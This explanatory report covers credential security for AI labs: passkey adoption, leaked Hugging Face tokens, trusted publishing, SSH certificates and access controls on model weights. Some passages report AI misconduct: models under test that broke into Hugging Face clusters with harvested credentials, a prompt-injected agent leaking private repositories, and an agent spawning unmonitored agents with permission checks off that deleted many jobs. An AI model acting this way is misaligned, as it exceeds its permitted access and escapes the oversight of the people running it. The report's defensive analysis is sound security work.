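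Launchpad, the site where Canonical builds the packages for Ubuntu Linux, lets developers protect access tokens with security keys. Ubuntu is common on machine-learning servers. Developers' tools sign in to Launchpad with a saved token, which malware can copy. Sneddon (2026), in *Canonical adds FIDO2 hardware key support to Launchpad*, reports that developers can now replace the saved token with a credential that is useless without their security key. To start work, the developer touches the key and enters its PIN, and Launchpad issues a token that soon expires. Malware could use that token until it expired but couldn't get another. The feature is optional and works only with USB keys, not passkeys stored on a phone or laptop.

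GitHub and Hugging Face are still among a minority of websites that accept passkeys. For *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026) built a program that finds a website's login page and looks for signs of passkeys, such as a labelled button or a call to the browser's WebAuthn functions. They ran it on the 100,000 most popular sites and found passkey support on 11.3% of those it could scan. The share was 20% among the top 100 sites and 6.9% among those ranked between 50,000 and 100,000.

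The program counted any site that offered "Sign in with Google" or something similar, since a user can sign in to Google with a passkey. About three quarters of the sites with passkey support offered Google sign-in, so these figures include some sites that have not added passkeys themselves. When Bhardwaj and Sastry checked the program against a volunteer-run directory, it missed 20 of the 163 listed sites, several of which showed passkey options only to people who already had an account. The researchers measured how many sites offer passkeys and have no data on how many people use them. They found that the big services mostly offer passkeys in addition to passwords and older kinds of MFA, as GitHub and Hugging Face do.

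### A lab that chooses the strictest settings

Suppose a lab has 30 staff and keeps its code in a GitHub organisation and its models in a Hugging Face organisation. Four outside collaborators at a university can open some of the GitHub repositories, and a bot account, also an outside collaborator, posts test results every night. All 30 staff have 2FA on GitHub. Twelve have security keys, and five still have text messages registered.

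The lab starts with the sites' own settings. After a week's notice, it allows only "secure" 2FA methods on GitHub and requires 2FA on Hugging Face. Two of the staff who use text messages for 2FA missed the notice, and GitHub blocks them until they switch to an authenticator app. GitHub removes a collaborator who also used text messages, and she loses her copy of a private repository. It also removes the bot, which had no 2FA, so the nightly test results stop appearing until someone sets up 2FA for the bot and invites it back.

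Every member of staff can now sign in to GitHub with an app code, so an attacker with a relay can phish any of the 30, including the 12 with security keys, and needs to succeed with only one. The lab has protected itself against phone-number hijacking but has hardly changed its exposure to relay attacks.

The lab then moves to plans that include single sign-on, connects both organisations to its identity provider and sets the identity provider to accept only security keys. Each person gets two keys, so that nobody who loses one has to call the help desk. The lab also has to deal with credentials created before the change. GitHub (2026) introduced an export for enterprise owners that lists every SSH key and token with access to the enterprise, including when someone created it and last used it. The lab uses this list to delete the credentials nobody needs.

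A relay attack on a member of staff now fails at the identity provider, before the attacker reaches any private repository in either organisation. Several things remain phishable:

| What the attacker tricks someone into giving | Who is exposed | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Password and app code for a personal GitHub account | All 30 staff | Their profile, settings and personal repositories |
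| Password and app code for a collaborator's GitHub account | The four collaborators | The lab's repositories that the collaborator can open |
| Password and app code for a Hugging Face account | All 30 staff, unless SSO has replaced the Hugging Face login | Models and datasets in their own name |
| Approval of a device code | Anyone who signs in from the command line | A token with some or all of that person's access |
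| A replacement key | The help desk | Everything the impersonated person can reach |
| SSO recovery codes, which work when the identity provider is down | The organisation's owners | The GitHub organisation |

The lab could remove the first row for its private work by giving staff managed GitHub accounts. It could also turn on Proof of Presence if it uses Entra ID. The collaborators would need accounts at the identity provider and their own keys. Device codes and the help desk are harder to remove because both exist for people who can't sign in the normal way.

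Researchers' personal accounts probably deserve more attention than labs give them. If a well-known researcher publishes models under her own name on Hugging Face, people will download a poisoned model from her account almost as readily as from the lab's. The lab can't impose a sign-in policy on that account. It can give her a security key and ask her to use it, but she would still have to notice when a fake sign-in page asked for a code instead.

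## Access tokens and automated jobs

A lab that requires a security key from every employee still has programs that sign in without one. Every night, a job on GitHub might test the lab's code, download a dataset, fine-tune a model and upload the result to Hugging Face. Nobody is there to touch a key, so the job uses an access token, which Hugging Face accepts from any computer that sends it.

### Why MFA doesn't cover tokens

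Programmers call this a bearer token because anyone who holds it can use it. When a request arrives, the site checks that it issued the token and looks up what the token allows. The site cannot tell whether the request came from the lab's job or from a thief who copied the token.

MFA applies, at most, when a person creates a token. After that, the token works without a second factor, and GitHub notes that turning on 2FA later doesn't revoke it or change what it can do. A lab that introduces security keys therefore still has all its existing tokens, including any that an intruder created.

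An automated job needs its access token as soon as it starts, so somebody has to store the token beforehand. Usually a developer saves it as a "secret" in the code host's settings, and the host passes it to the job each time it runs. The same developer may have another copy in a configuration file on her laptop and a third in a notebook she once shared with a colleague, and a thief needs only one of these copies to use the token.

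### How many tokens leak

Hugging Face tokens are easy to search for because they start with "hf_". Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, looked for them in public code on GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub showed only the first 100 results of any search, so Lanyado repeated the search with different pairs of letters after the prefix. Lanyado then sent each string to a Hugging Face function that reports a token's owner and permissions.

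The search found 1,681 working tokens for the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these tokens, 655 had write permission, including 77 that could write to organisations' repositories. The tokens gave full control over the pages where Meta published Llama 2, EleutherAI published Pythia and BigScience published Bloom, all models with millions of downloads. To prove this, Lanyado created an empty repository called "test" under Meta's name. The tokens also gave access to more than ten thousand private models. Security keys would not have prevented any of this access, even if every owner had used one.

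Lanyado gained access to a private Microsoft model using a token that Hugging Face had already retired. Hugging Face had removed write access from such tokens, but it blocked read access only through a check in its Python library, which Lanyado bypassed by editing the library. Hugging Face fixed this after the report, and many of the affected organisations revoked their tokens the same day.

Two years later, the security company Wiz searched for leaks from the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found verified secrets from 65% of those with a presence on GitHub. The researchers looked in places that ordinary scanners miss, such as deleted forks, the logs of automated jobs and employees' personal repositories. One company leaked a secret even though it had no public repositories. A Hugging Face token that another company left in a deleted fork gave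 access to about 1,000 private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either didn't reach the company or got no reply, which is worrying because a leaked token works until somebody revokes it.

The largest count comes from GitGuardian (2026), which sells software for finding leaked secrets. It detected 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. About 1.28 million were for AI services, up 81%. GitGuardian found more than 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face keys, roughly as many as in 2024.

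That number is not comparable with Lanyado's 1,681, since Lanyado counted only tokens that worked. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) notes of an earlier GitGuardian count that detecting a secret doesn't establish that it was live or that anyone exploited it. Still, 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 were unrevoked four years later, according to daily.dev's summary of the 2026 report.

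Developers can leak tokens even when they store them as the host recommends. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, scanned 972,546 AI apps on Hugging Face and two similar platforms. They flagged 936 that stored their secrets as recommended but might print them in public logs. The researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed many real leaks. The recommended storage isn't completely safe either, since in 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the secrets of its hosted apps.

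### Narrow scope, expiry and service accounts

The simplest remedy is to give each token less access. In the Wiz case, a fine-grained token for one repository would have exposed one private model instead of about 1,000. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) describes controls that let Enterprise customers require fine-grained tokens, approve each one and revoke them. A stolen fine-grained token still works indefinitely unless revoked, but it gives access to less.

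Hosts can also look for leaks. Hugging Face scans its repositories and emails the owner when it finds a working secret. GitHub revokes any of its own tokens that someone pushes to a public repository, without waiting for the owner to act.

An expiry date limits how long a forgotten copy of a token remains dangerous, and GitHub lets users set one on personal access tokens. But someone has to replace the token before it expires or the nightly job fails, so a busy researcher will be tempted to choose a date far in the future.

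A program can fetch short-lived tokens automatically, but it may need a permanent secret to do so. Hugging Face offers Enterprise customers a service that lets a lab's own server request tokens for its staff. These tokens last eight hours by default, and an administrator can extend that to 30 days. The server identifies itself with a stored client secret. This secret would be much more useful to a thief than an eight-hour token because, as Hugging Face warns, anyone who has it can issue tokens for any member of the organisation.

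If a researcher sets up the nightly job with her own token, the job depends on her account. When she leaves, the lab must either break the job or keep a former employee's account open. Service accounts at Hugging Face avoid this problem because they belong to the organisation. Administrators can see what each account is for and replace its tokens without disrupting anyone's personal work. But the job still has a stored token, and a copy of it works until an administrator revokes it.

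### Exchanging a job's identity for a token

Workload identity federation removes the need for a stored token. The service that runs a job can already identify the job, so it can sign a statement of the job's identity, which the job exchanges for a token that soon expires. PyPI (2023) introduced the idea to Python developers as "trusted publishers" in April 2023. npm adopted it later, and Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced it for models and datasets on 8 June 2026.

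Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* uses the example of a company called acme, which keeps its training code on GitHub and publishes a model on Hugging Face. Somebody with write access to the model first opens its settings and registers three facts about the job that may publish it: the GitHub repository (acme/awesome-model-training), the branch (main) and the workflow (publish.yml, the file that lists the job's steps). A developer then adds a line to publish.yml that allows the job to request identity statements. After that, every run goes as follows:

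1. The job asks GitHub for an identity statement addressed to Hugging Face.
2. GitHub fills in the statement from its own records of the job, signs it and returns it.
3. The job sends the statement to Hugging Face and names the repository it wants to change.
4. Hugging Face checks GitHub's signature and compares the statement with the registered facts. Every one must match exactly.
5. Hugging Face issues a token that works for 60 minutes and only on that repository.
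6. The job uploads the model, and Hugging Face attributes the upload to a system user, with a reference to the job that made it.

Shortened to its main fields, the statement in acme's case would look something like this:

```
{"iss":"https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com",
 "aud":"https://huggingface.co",
 "repository":"acme/awesome-model-training",
 "ref":"refs/heads/main",
 "workflow_ref":"acme/awesome-model-training/.github/
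                 workflows/publish.yml@refs/heads/main"}
```

The first field, "iss", is the issuer, here GitHub's service for automated jobs. The second, "aud", is the audience, the site that the statement is for. Much like the site name in a security key's signature, it prevents a dishonest site that receives a statement addressed to itself from using that statement at Hugging Face. A security key signs a fresh challenge for each sign-in, but anyone who intercepts an identity statement can exchange it for tokens until it expires.

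GitHub writes the remaining fields, so the job can't falsify them. But a lab can still make its rules too loose. OpenAI accepts the same kind of statement for access to its models, and its *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* warns customers against checking only who owns the repository. Under that rule, any job in any of acme's repositories could get a token, including one in an intern's test project. OpenAI also prefers checking the full path of the workflow file to checking the workflow's name, because developers can rename a workflow and two files can share a name.

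Hugging Face also accepts statements from build services other than GitHub, from cloud providers and from a company's own identity provider, so a training run on a private cluster could use the scheme too. Hugging Face doesn't renew the tokens, but a run that saves a checkpoint every six hours can exchange a new statement for a new token before each upload.

Reading is more restricted than writing. A researcher can register a job on her own account to let it download gated models, which are public models whose owners decide who gets access. The resulting token is read-only and can't read her private repositories. A job that trains on several private datasets may therefore still need a stored token.

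### What a thief can do in an hour

If acme's job prints its token in a public log and a stranger finds it a few hours later, the damage depends on the kind of token.

| | Permanent write token | Token from a trusted publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Does it still work at breakfast? | Yes, until somebody revokes it | No, it expired by 3 a.m. |
| What could it change? | Every repository its owner can change | One repository |
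| Where else might a thief find it? | Host settings, laptops, old commits, deleted forks | A job that is running or has just finished |
| What does acme have to do? | Revoke it, then replace it in every job that uses it | Fix the job so that it stops printing tokens |

Lanyado and Wiz found access tokens in old code long after the jobs that used them had finished. Most of these tokens would have been harmless if they had expired after an hour.

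A token that lasts an hour gives malware already running inside the job enough time to steal a model or upload a poisoned one. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Uploading a poisoned model could be just as quick, and that model stays on the site after the token expires. PyPI limits its tokens to 15 minutes, which helps a little, but a small Python package uploads in seconds.

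### Whoever can change the workflow can publish

In acme's set-up, Hugging Face accepts any upload that GitHub runs from publish.yml on the main branch, so anyone who can edit that file can make it upload anything. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* therefore advises maintainers to "treat your Trusted Publishers as if they are API tokens". GitHub warns that trusting the wrong repository or workflow is equivalent to sharing a token. Posit, the data-science software company, has added the same scheme to its publishing service, and its *Trusted publishing* notes that anyone who can push to the authorised repository can publish.

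An attacker might use a fake sign-in page to get into the GitHub account of an acme developer who uses an authenticator app, then add a line to publish.yml that swaps the weights before the upload. GitHub would sign an accurate statement about the job, Hugging Face would find that every field matches, and the poisoned model would appear on acme's official page. Strict MFA on Hugging Face would not prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need an account there. A GitHub rule that only security keys can open an account with write access would stop the attack.

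A lab can also require a second person to review every change to the main branch. GitHub can also hold a job until a named reviewer approves it. PyPI recommends this for publishing because, by default, anyone who can commit freely can also alter the workflow and trigger it. According to npm, trusted publishers that maintainers have set up since 3 September 2026 can only stage a new version unless the maintainer also allows direct publishing.

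Any step of a publishing job may be able to request an identity statement, so a malicious package that the job installs could request one and exchange it. PyPI recommends splitting the work into two jobs. The first installs the packages and builds the release without permission to request statements, and the second only uploads the finished files. This is especially important for machine-learning projects, which tend to install many packages. The split doesn't help if the malicious package has already altered the files that the second job uploads.

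A service can also keep trusting an account name after its owner has changed. If a GitLab user deletes an account and someone else registers the same name, PyPI will accept the new owner's identity claims as valid. GitHub has moved to immutable subject claims, which should make reused names less useful to an attacker. These are the default for repositories created since 15 July 2026, but owners of older repositories have to opt in.

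PyPI attaches trusted publishers to projects, not people, so removing a maintainer does not remove the publishers they registered. Hugging Face's arrangement seems to carry a similar risk. Anyone with write access to a model can manage its publishers, so an intruder who briefly controls such an account could register their own GitHub repository and keep publishing after the account's owner changes the password. Hugging Face logs each addition, so after a break-in somebody should check that log as well as the list of passkeys.

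### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a malicious dataset ran code on a data-processing machine. Staff don't sign in to that machine, so the attackers never had to get past a sign-in page. From there, according to Hugging Face, they harvested cloud and cluster credentials and used them to reach several internal clusters over a weekend. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the attackers were OpenAI models under test.

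Security keys for all staff would have made no difference to those steps, because the clusters were accepting service credentials. Workload identity federation might have helped, but only to a limited extent, because an intruder who controls a machine can usually request tokens as that machine for as long as the control lasts. Short-lived tokens mainly spare the owner from hunting for stolen copies afterwards. How far an intruder gets in the meantime depends on what the machine can access, so a machine that reads strangers' datasets should have very little access.

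During the clean-up, Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution and recommended that users replace their access tokens. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July for help revoking Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, but Hugging Face had already revoked them.

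### Agents that act with a developer's tokens

An AI coding agent is a program that can read a project, run commands and push changes for a developer. It usually runs on her laptop under her user account, so it can use any credentials she has stored there. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the typical ones as an SSH key, a GitHub token, a cloud login and an npm token. Unlike a build job's steps, which are fixed, an agent's steps aren't known in advance.

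Ganesan gives three reasons why a stored token is riskier with an agent than with a person. The agent reads text from strangers, which can contain instructions that the agent then follows, an attack called prompt injection. It starts other programs that its own safeguards don't cover. It also acts faster than anyone can check.

In a 2025 example of the first, an attacker posted an issue (a public bug report) in a public GitHub repository. When the developer's agent read it, the agent opened the developer's private repositories and copied their contents into a public pull request. The attacker stole no password or token. The agent already had a token that covered every repository the developer could reach, and it used that token as GitHub allows. A fine-grained token limited to the public repository would have kept the agent from reading the private ones.

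Malware can also use agents to search for secrets, as the altered nx packages of August 2025 did by starting any AI tools they found on the victim's machine. Ganesan reports that the attackers collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

Agents may also be adding to the number of leaked tokens. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits co-written by Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets, about twice the usual rate of 1.5%. GitGuardian thinks people who build things faster also paste keys into files more often, and the comparison can't separate the tool's effect from that of the developers or projects using it. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to connect to outside services. Ganesan notes that 2,117 of those secrets were valid.

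Requiring a touch on a security key for every action an agent takes has the same problem as keeping SSH keys on hardware. If the agent pushes once every five minutes, its owner has to touch the key 96 times in an eight-hour day, and by the afternoon they would be doing so without checking what they were approving.

Ganesan proposes asking for approval less often. The developer uses her passkey once to sign a mandate that states which services the agent may use, for which actions and until when. A separate program on her computer holds the agent's private keys in secure hardware, where the agent can't read them, and signs routine requests that fall within the mandate. For a risky action, such as publishing a package, the program sends a description to her phone. She approves with her passkey, and her signature covers only that action, so nobody can reuse it for another. The software that runs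 the agent supplies the site's address from the live connection, as a browser does for WebAuthn, so a malicious instruction can't redirect the signature to another site. An agent could still be tricked into misusing a service that the mandate allows. Ganesan hasn't built a full implementation, and the security analysis is an informal argument.

Some systems already draw this line between routine and risky actions, without the cryptography. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run computing jobs. The agents can read logs and documentation freely and, by default, can change files in the user's own project. Submitting a job requires the user's confirmation by default, even if she has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Submitting a training run is a similar decision, since it can tie up expensive machines and give code access to private data.

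However, people don't always read what they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. The sample came from social media, referrals and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The result is still plausible, because reviewing code is an established part of the job, while a permission prompt interrupts it.

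A required touch therefore seems practical for actions that are rare and hard to undo: publishing a model, creating a token, adding a trusted publisher, or changing the workflow that publishes. A developer might do these a few times a week and would have reason to stop and read. For everything else, the agent should use a short-lived token that gives access only to the current project. The site should enforce the touch itself, because in some of the incidents Ganesan describes, a malicious repository switched off the agent's built-in controls.

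## Access to training clusters and model weights

A lab's most valuable weights are usually its unpublished ones, which are in storage attached to the training cluster. A researcher passes through several systems to reach them, and most of these systems rely on an earlier sign-in. Her security key therefore protects the weights only where a system is set to require it again.

### What each layer checks

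Suppose a researcher wants to open a checkpoint of an unreleased model to find out why a training run went wrong. At a lab with strict controls, her request might pass through six layers.

| Layer | What it checks | Does she touch her key? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Her PIN or password, and a signature from her key | Yes |
| Managed laptop | A credential that the company installed on this computer | No |
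| Private network or gateway | Her session and her laptop | Usually not |
| Cluster login | A short-lived SSH certificate or similar credential | Only if the lab requires a new sign-in before issuing it |
| Temporary role | Her reason, and a colleague's approval | At Anthropic, yes |
| Weight storage | Whether her role may read this file | No |

A system that accepts sign-ins only from company laptops stops some attacks that get past weak authentication, and the check requires no action from the user. In a relay attack, the attacker signs in from their own server, so the system rejects the attempt even if the victim has typed a valid code. The check does not protect against malware on the laptop itself.

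Network checks also limit the use of stolen tokens. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described rejecting operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. A thief would have to use the token from inside the company's network, for example through the victim's own laptop, where monitoring is more likely to detect the misuse.

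The storage system receives a token for a role and checks what that role allows, without checking for a security key. If the lab gives a researcher the role permanently, the only touch protecting the weights is the one she made when she signed in that morning. Requiring a second touch when she requests the role closes much of this gap, and it adds little work if she needs the weights only occasionally.

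Anthropic also makes privileged cloud identities authenticate again every hour. That would mean about eight sign-ins in a working day, although the company doesn't specify whether each one requires touching a security key.

### The 2020 supercomputer intrusions

Researchers traditionally log in to shared computers with SSH keys that never expire. In May 2020, attackers used stolen SSH credentials to get into supercomputers across Europe. The University of Edinburgh shut off access to ARCHER, then Britain's national academic supercomputer. Several German centres and the Swiss national centre also closed their machines to users. At some sites the attackers installed software that mined the cryptocurrency Monero.

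The attackers could move between countries because researchers log in to centres in different countries. A physicist may have accounts at three centres and keep a private key at one for logging in to the next. An intruder at the first centre can copy that key, log in at the second as the physicist, and look for more keys there. Each centre was therefore exposed to the weakest security among the places where its users had accounts.

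ARCHER stayed closed to users for more than a week. Its operators cancelled all passwords and SSH keys, and afterwards required both a key and a password. This is better than a key alone, but malware on a researcher's computer can copy the key file and record the password as she types it.

### How SSH certificates work

An SSH certificate replaces the permanent key with one that works for a few hours. It is a signed statement that whoever holds a particular key may log in under a particular username until a particular time. The signature comes from the lab's certificate authority, a service that every machine in the cluster trusts. A researcher gets her certificate as follows:

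1. A program on her laptop generates a new SSH key pair.
2. The program opens her browser, and she signs in at the identity provider with her security key.
3. The program sends the new public key to the certificate authority, along with proof that she has signed in.
4. The authority looks up which cluster accounts she may use and signs a certificate.
5. When she connects, the cluster checks the signature, username and expiry time, and her laptop proves that it has the matching private key.

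With OpenSSH, the authority can do the fourth step with one command:

```
ssh-keygen -s lab_ca -I "J. Smith" -n jsmith -V +8h id_ed25519.pub
```

Here "lab_ca" is the authority's private key, "J. Smith" is a label that appears in the cluster's logs, "jsmith" is the account she may use, and "+8h" makes the certificate expire after eight hours. The last item is the public key from her laptop.

A copy of her key file is then useless to anyone who finds it the following week. When she leaves the company, the authority stops issuing certificates to her, so administrators don't have to search thousands of machines for her old keys. If European centres had used eight-hour certificates in 2020, the attackers would have had to use each stolen credential the same day.

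During those eight hours, however, a thief who copies the certificate and the private key can log in without the security key. OpenSSH lets the authority reduce this risk by limiting a certificate to certain network addresses. An SSH key held on the security key itself would resist copying altogether, but it wouldn't expire.

Two details of SSH can let access outlast a certificate's time limit. The server checks the certificate only when a connection opens, so an open connection can continue after the certificate expires unless the lab cuts it off. SSH servers also normally accept any public key listed in a file in the user's home directory. An intruder with ten minutes of access could add a key to that file and return months later. A lab that introduces certificates therefore needs to make its servers ignore the file.

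The certificate authority's private key is an attractive target, since anyone who has it can issue a certificate in any name. It belongs in dedicated hardware that signs certificates but doesn't export the key.

Kubernetes clusters have their own login method, but they can also use short-lived credentials issued by the identity provider instead of saved ones.

### Two public research machines

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) offers its thousands of users short-lived SSH certificates through a service called sshproxy. A user runs a program, enters her password and a one-time code, and receives an SSH key and certificate that are valid for 24 hours by default. Until they expire, she can open as many connections as she likes without entering another code.

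This solves the problem of 2020, but the certificate is only as resistant to phishing as the sign-in used to obtain it. In a relay attack, an attacker could use a code valid for about a minute to gain a day of access.

Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia AI chips, has users sign in through a browser. Researchers generally use their existing university account, and a program called Clifton then fetches a certificate that lasts 12 hours. Because the sign-in happens in a browser, users can use a security key if their university supports it, which a prompt for a typed code doesn't allow. But the strength of each sign-in depends partly on the user's university, so an attacker can look for a project member whose university still accepts codes sent by text message.

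Both centres serve outside researchers who bring their own computers, so they can't require managed laptops. A company training its own models can require them, and it can also buy every employee two keys. The academic systems still show that certificates are practical for large numbers of people who have little patience for security procedures.

### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic has published the most detail and keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to its models' capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, the company planned to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" and to grant temporary access only after a prompt on a hardware device, a justification and an employee's approval.

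Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that this system was in use. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's name for the safeguards it applies to models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Staff in general use hardware keys for multi-factor authentication. Any employee who needs the weights has to:

- authenticate with a physical security key;
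- give a reason;
- get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request;
- finish before the permission times out.

Anthropic doesn't disclose how long the permission lasts. In repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure, it also requires signed commits and, for some changes, extra reviews. These measures were among more than 100 new controls. The company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do.

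The February 2026 risk report listed ten notable controls, including two-party approval and hardware keys "bound to specific domains". According to a security commentary on the next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic listed the same ten controls again but redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the hardware key requirement has exceptions.

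The commentary also describes an incident on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task, and old instructions caused it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring didn't cover these agents, and people found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A stronger sign-in would have changed nothing, because the employee was allowed to be on the cluster and the problem was how much the agents could do with the employee's access.

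OpenAI has disclosed more about how it grants access than about how people sign in. In 2024, it required approval from more than one party for access to storage containing model weights, and its AccessManager tool let these grants expire unless someone renewed them. GPT-4 suggested the narrowest role that would give access to a given resource, and a person checked the suggestion. This addresses a common cause of excessive access, since researchers who can't find the right narrow role tend to ask for a broad one.

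OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, gives its more recent position. It lists multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging as examples of the access controls on unreleased weights. It doesn't specify the kind of multi-factor authentication, which could be a hardware key or an app code. In a document for governments, OpenAI refers to "hardware-backed security", which could equally mean security keys or chips in its servers.

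OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, since the Hugging Face intrusion, the company has reduced standing privileges in its research environments and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It made these changes mainly to contain its own models. They also protect against a criminal with a stolen session, who could exploit the same unused permissions as a model that breaks out of its sandbox.

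Other developers have mostly published aims. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts 11 company policies that cover the security of model weights. In its framework, Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability. In theirs, Microsoft promises to limit who can reach the weights of its most capable models, Meta promises to restrict its riskiest models to a small group of experts, and xAI promises to prevent theft by a determined attacker without state backing. None of the 2025 versions of these four frameworks describes how employees sign in to reach the weights. Google's staff have used security keys since 2017, but under a company-wide rule that contains no details specific to the weights.

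### What a second person adds

Two-party control means that an intruder needs more than one stolen account. Suppose each employee's account has a 2% chance of takeover in a given year. If one account is enough to read the weights, the yearly risk from that account is 2%, or 1 in 50. If the intruder needs two particular accounts and the takeovers are independent, the risk is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004,

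which is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. The intruder also has to control both accounts at once. If each takeover lasts a week before somebody notices, two takeovers in the same year have about a 4% chance of overlapping, which brings the risk down to roughly 1 in 65,000.

Real labs will get much less protection than this, for several reasons. One is that an intruder doesn't need two particular accounts. If 20 people can request access and 10 others can approve it, any one account from each group is enough. The chance that at least one of the 20 loses an account during the year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and for the 10 approvers it is 18%. The chance of both is about 6%. Two-party control therefore cuts the risk from 33% to 6%, which is worthwhile but much smaller than the fifty-fold reduction in the simple case. Shorter lists of people who can request or approve access would lower the risk further.

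The intruder may not need the approver's account, because an approver who trusts a colleague and sees a plausible reason may approve a request the intruder makes in that colleague's name. If approvers approve one in ten false requests, the risk for the original pair from this route is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%, which is five times the risk that both accounts are compromised. Phoning the colleague before approving would reduce this risk more than giving the approver a better key.

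The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The 2022 phishing campaign reached many Cloudflare employees almost at once, and a requester and an approver on the same team would probably receive the same message. Both also depend on the same identity provider. An identity provider administrator who can replace lost keys can do so for both accounts, and so can an intruder who controls the administrator's account.

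Suppose a quarter of each account's 2% risk comes from a shared cause like this, which takes over both accounts together. The shared cause has a yearly chance of 0.5%, and each account separately has about a 1.5% chance of takeover from other causes. The risk that both fall is then

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.015 × 0.015 ≈ 0.0052,

or about 1 in 190. That is 13 times the figure for independent accounts, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Making the separate sign-ins stronger would hardly change it. The lab would do better to require two people for any change to an approver's keys, and to make sure that no single administrator can both reset an account and grant access to weights.

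Security keys still help, because phishing is one of the most likely ways for an attacker to compromise both the requester and the approver, and keys stop its most common form. But if the help desk will replace a key after a phone call, the same caller can try impersonating each of them.

### What a time limit adds

Time limits on access reduce the number of hours in which a stolen account is useful. A researcher who gets access to the weights for eight hours a month has it for 8 of about 730 hours. If a thief takes over her account at a random moment and can use it only briefly, the chance of finding the access open is about 1.1%, compared with 100% if she had standing access.

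Thieves often steal a session while its owner is at work, which makes the comparison less favourable. Eight hours out of a working month of 160 is 5%. And a thief who can wait does much better:

| How long the thief keeps control | Chance of an open grant, 8 hours a month | With standing access |
|---|---|---|
| A moment, at any hour | 1% | 100% |
| A moment, during working hours | 5% | 100% |
| One week | 24% | 100% |
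| One month or more | Close to 100% | 100% |

The figure for a week assumes one continuous eight-hour grant each month, at a random time. Time limits therefore work well against someone with only a few hours to use a stolen cookie, but badly against malware that stays on the laptop until the researcher next requests access. The colleague's approval doesn't stop such malware either, because the request is genuine. This is why the laptop check and how quickly the lab detects malware matter so much at this stage.

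Limiting the rate of outgoing data makes the time limit more effective. Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights, and it considers this control more specific to protecting weights than two-party approval, which other security-conscious companies already used. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the lab caps outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second. Copying the whole model would take 44 hours. A thief with an eight-hour access grant could copy 360 gigabytes, less than a fifth of the model, and the long stream of traffic would be conspicuous. Anthropic doesn't publish its actual limits, and in 2025 it called its controls preliminary.

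### People who don't need to sign in

Employees of a cloud provider may be able to reach the machines that hold a lab's weights without going through the lab's identity provider. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are in data centres that other companies run. All three also develop their own models.

Critics have argued that this conflicts with Anthropic's policy, which includes corporate espionage teams among the attackers it defends against. They say a senior executive at a cloud provider could order such a team to take the weights. The team would have physical access to the servers and could alter the records of who had been there. Extracting data from a running machine under those conditions would take some skill, but not the resources of a state. The controls above would not apply because the team would not need to sign in.

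A member of Anthropic's security leadership replied that ASL-3 protections extend to all its cloud environments, but declined to discuss particular partnerships. Under the 2025 announcement, partners must have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication and approval for access to deployed models. Another reply was that the large providers build their systems to keep their own staff out. Amazon's Nitro system, for example, gives its operators no administrative access to customer data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap in that claim.

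The reply about Nitro is convincing for remote access by a single dishonest employee, which seems the likelier threat. It is less convincing for a team with unlimited time with the hardware, since researchers have often defeated chips under those conditions. An executive seems unlikely to order such a theft, because it would be a serious crime and discovery would do the provider enormous damage. But outsiders can't check how well the machines would resist, and Anthropic's requirement that partners use multi-factor authentication does nothing to prevent this kind of theft.

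Anthropic is also taking on more of this problem itself as it builds its own data centres. In October 2026, it added the physical security of data centres to a list of improvements, most of which it aims to finish by 1 July 2027. It has also built prototypes of isolated research environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. In May, it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

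### Where keys fit in RAND's security levels

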